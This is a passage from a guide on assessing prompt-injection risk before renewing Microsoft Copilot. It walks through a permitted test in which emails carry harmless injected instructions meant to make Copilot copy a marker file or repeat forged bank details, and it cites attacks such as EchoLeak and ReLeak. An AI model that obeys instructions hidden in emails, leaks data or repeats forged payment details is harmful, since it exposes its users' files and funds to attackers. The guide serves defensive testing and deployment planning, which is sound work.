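The ReLeak sandbox attack supports this objection, since a questionnaire cannot uncover a flaw that the vendor does not know about. If Ruben had asked in July 2026 whether Copilot's code sandbox could send data out, Microsoft could have given a specific, written answer, citing documentation that ruled it out, and still have been wrong.

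Due diligence questions can still be useful if the answers affect what the customer does. Before looking for each answer, Ruben writes down what he would do if it were bad, and he drops any question whose answer would change nothing. Without an attack success rate, he has to assume that some injected emails will get through, so he limits what they could reach. Without notice of model changes, he has to repeat his tests on a schedule. If Microsoft does not treat false answers as a vulnerability, Lindhaven needs its own check on payments.

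The objection is right about priorities, though. If Ruben has two weeks, he should spend perhaps a day on the questions and most of the rest on permissions, because that work reduces what an attacker can take even if the vendor is not candid.

### A permitted test with harmless data

In its rules for security testing, Microsoft encourages people to try to break through the boundaries of its AI systems, including restrictions in the system prompt, provided they stay within their own tenant or have explicit permission. The ban in its Product Terms on evading those restrictions therefore probably doesn't prevent a customer from testing. However, the terms still apply under the testing rules, so a company planning anything unusual should ask Microsoft first.

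Microsoft forbids testers from accessing other people's data, using its services for phishing, overloading its servers or generating excessive automated traffic. Test emails should therefore go only to accounts the testers control. GitHub has its own process for reporting vulnerabilities, and customers of other vendors need to check those vendors' rules.

Microsoft may interrupt even a valid test, and it may suspend the account of someone who breaks the rules. Ruben therefore tests in a separate trial tenant, so that a mistake cannot cut Lindhaven off from its email. The trial tenant needs the same security licences as the company's working tenant, because otherwise he would be testing different filters.

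1. Ruben creates two test employees and gives them invented emails and documents. Microsoft asks participants in its Copilot bounty to put the string "MSOBB" in the name of the test account or tenant where possible, and he does the same.
2. He puts a marker in one file. The marker is a made-up code, such as HERON-4471, that appears nowhere else and has no value to anyone.
3. From an outside account that he owns, he sends the test employees messages that resemble ordinary supplier mail. Each also contains a harmless instruction, for instance to add the word "heron" to an answer or to copy the marker into a draft addressed to the other test employee.
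4. He signs in as a test employee and asks ordinary questions. Each time, he records whether Copilot retrieved the email, whether it followed the instruction, and whether the marker appeared outside its file.
5. He turns on the limits that Lindhaven plans to use, repeats some of the questions, and checks that the audit log names the emails and files Copilot read.
6. If an instruction exposes a vulnerability, he stops, saves the evidence and reports it to Microsoft. Its rules forbid any use of a flaw beyond the initial proof that it exists.

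Testing Lindhaven's own settings may be the most valuable part of Ruben's due diligence, because nobody else will do it, whereas Microsoft can test its filters far more thoroughly than he can. His tests should include the Sent Items and Drafts folders, where the rule for labelled emails has failed before.

A company with security specialists could automate some of this with PyRIT, a free Microsoft toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, as long as it kept the traffic low.

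NCSC-IE recommends setting the pass criteria before testing. Ilse and Ruben agree that if the marker leaks even once, Lindhaven will not renew until Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Without that agreement, they might be tempted to explain away a bad result as the renewal date approaches.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose Ruben continues until Copilot has retrieved a test email 300 times, and no instruction succeeds. Questions for which Copilot did not retrieve the email do not count, because the attack never reached the model.

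If each attempt has a true success rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, Ruben would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. The true rate may be far lower, but his test cannot show that.

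His attempts are unlikely to be independent. If he wrote 30 different emails and asked ten questions about each, in the worst case he has only 30 independent attempts, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent. Writing many different emails is therefore better than asking many questions about a few.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those Ruben tried. The coding tool that Heaton describes had a perfect score, but a new attack still succeeded against it. Ruben's emails would probably have missed EchoLeak's route too, because he is an IT administrator and doesn't have the expertise of a security research team like Aim Labs. In guidance published by ASD's ACSC in Australia, six national cyber agencies warn that current tests of AI agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions.

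A successful attack is harder to dismiss than a failed one, even though it does not give a precise success rate. If the marker got out on the 40th attempt and Ruben stopped there, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 9 per cent. He would still know that the route exists, which is enough reason to wait. If the marker never got out, he would know only that his test had found no reason to wait.

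Ruben also checks for false answers. He sends an email with new bank details for an invented supplier. If Copilot repeats them without a warning in, say, 9 of 40 answers, staff cannot rely on it for payment details.

### Lindhaven's decision

Ilse can deploy Copilot, deploy it with limits, or wait. She could deploy it without further limits if it read only material that Lindhaven could tolerate losing. She would wait if the marker had leaked, or if the job required Copilot to act on strangers' messages without approval. Purchasing falls between these cases, since Noor's contracts are valuable but she needs Copilot to read suppliers' emails.

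Ilse therefore renews with limits and makes a separate decision for each use:

| Use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from purchasing, sales and engineering | Deploy with limits | Staff need outside email. Ruben has narrowed their permissions, and Copilot cannot read files labelled confidential |
| Directors and the personnel department | Wait | Their files are the most sensitive. The rule that excludes outside email is still in preview |
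| Copilot Cowork and new agents | Wait | Lindhaven has no pressing need for them, and they could act on injected instructions |

The decision about directors follows Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, which recommends assessing what data Copilot can safely use and not making it central to highly confidential work. In guidance that CISA (2026) announced in May, the six agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and adding access and independence in stages. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that handles Noor's contracts. A company could reasonably accept a little more risk for an agent that only drafts, but Lindhaven loses little by waiting.

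Before applying the limits to everyone, Ilse tries them in Noor's department for four weeks, the length of the pilot in one of NCSC-IE's examples. The pilot will show whether staff can still find what they need. If they cannot, they may start pasting contracts into a free chatbot that Lindhaven does not control.

Some risks remain despite the limits, and Ilse assigns each one to a named person, because a risk assigned to "IT" or "management" can easily go unchecked.

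| Remaining risk | Owner | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email takes purchasing files | Noor, head of purchasing | Labels the most sensitive bids so that Copilot cannot read them, and warns suppliers after a leak |
| Copilot repeats forged bank details | Marjan, head of finance | Has someone ring the supplier on a known number before changing any account |
| A setting fails, or an update changes it | Ruben, IT administrator | Repeats the marker test every month and can switch Copilot off without asking |
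| An injection exposes personal data | Daan, personnel department | Keeps personnel files out of other departments' reach and prepares the notice to the regulator |
| The loss exceeds what the contract and insurance cover | Ilse, managing director | Accepts the loss in writing or buys more cover |

The owner of a risk has to be someone who can change how Lindhaven uses Copilot. Microsoft is therefore not in the table, although it has to repair its filters, and that repair would not recover a leaked price list. Ruben should not own every risk, because he cannot decide what a contract is worth or whether the company can afford to lose it. Each owner needs a deputy in case an attack comes during the summer holidays.

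### A firm without a security team

A twelve-person architects' office has nobody like Ruben, and running 300 tests would be impractical. It can start with the checklist for small businesses from ASD's ACSC, which names Microsoft Copilot among the tools it covers. Its nine points include where the vendor stores data, who owns it, whether the vendor trains models on it, and what to do after an incident. The guidance explains prompt injection, but none of the nine points mentions it. The office should add three questions: which strangers can send text to the copilot, what the copilot can send out, and who confirms new bank details by phone.

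The architects' best protection may be to buy a product with less access. In NCSC-IE's example, a government department of about 500 people chooses an assistant that has no access to mailboxes, calendars or shared files. Staff paste or upload only what they want help with. A stranger's email can then reach the model only if someone pastes or uploads it, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal much less. The architects would have to search for material themselves, but the assistant could still draft letters and summarise reports.

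Uploaded documents can still contain injections. The department in the example tells staff to upload only files whose full contents they have inspected. This rule is hard to follow when an attacker has hidden the text, so the office should treat it as a reason to be careful with outsiders' files, not as a reliable defence.

If the office wants a copilot that reads its email, it can leave agents and unnecessary connectors off, remove sharing links that are open to everyone, and give licences only to people who will use them. One partner can do this in an afternoon or pay the reseller to do it. The office should also test the block on one file by asking the copilot to summarise it, and write down in advance whom to call after an incident.

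### When to review the decision

NCSC-IE recommends retesting after model updates, major patches and changes to the system prompt. A Copilot customer cannot see Microsoft's system prompt and may not hear about a new model, so it also needs to retest on a regular schedule. The department in the Irish example reviews its logs every month and checks that no update has reset its privacy settings. Ruben can review the logs and check the settings when he repeats the marker test, and the log's model field may show whether the model has changed. He can also leave a worthless "canary" file in the working tenant and set an alert for when anyone opens it, a technique Microsoft includes in its advice on detecting attacks.

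Some events should prompt a fresh review without waiting for the next scheduled one:

- Microsoft adds a feature that can send data, save files or run programs.
- Someone at Lindhaven adds a connector, an agent or a skill.
- The model changes, or a new company starts supplying it.
- Researchers disclose an attack, or Microsoft publishes an advisory.
- A monthly test fails, or an employee reports a strange answer.
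- Lindhaven gives Copilot more sensitive data or a new purpose, such as ranking job applicants.
- A control that Lindhaven is waiting for becomes available, as the rule on outside email should in June 2027.

The review should be in proportion to the event. CoSnitch affected only the consumer Copilot, so after its disclosure Ruben would only have needed to check whether anyone was using a personal account for work. ReLeak would have justified saving the logs that day and reconsidering who needs outside email in Copilot.

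Ruben should read Microsoft's advisories himself instead of relying on the news. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported SearchLeak 13 days after Microsoft's advisory, and the "attackers" in its title were researchers. Someone who saw only the headline would have started late and might have searched for a criminal campaign when there was no evidence of one.
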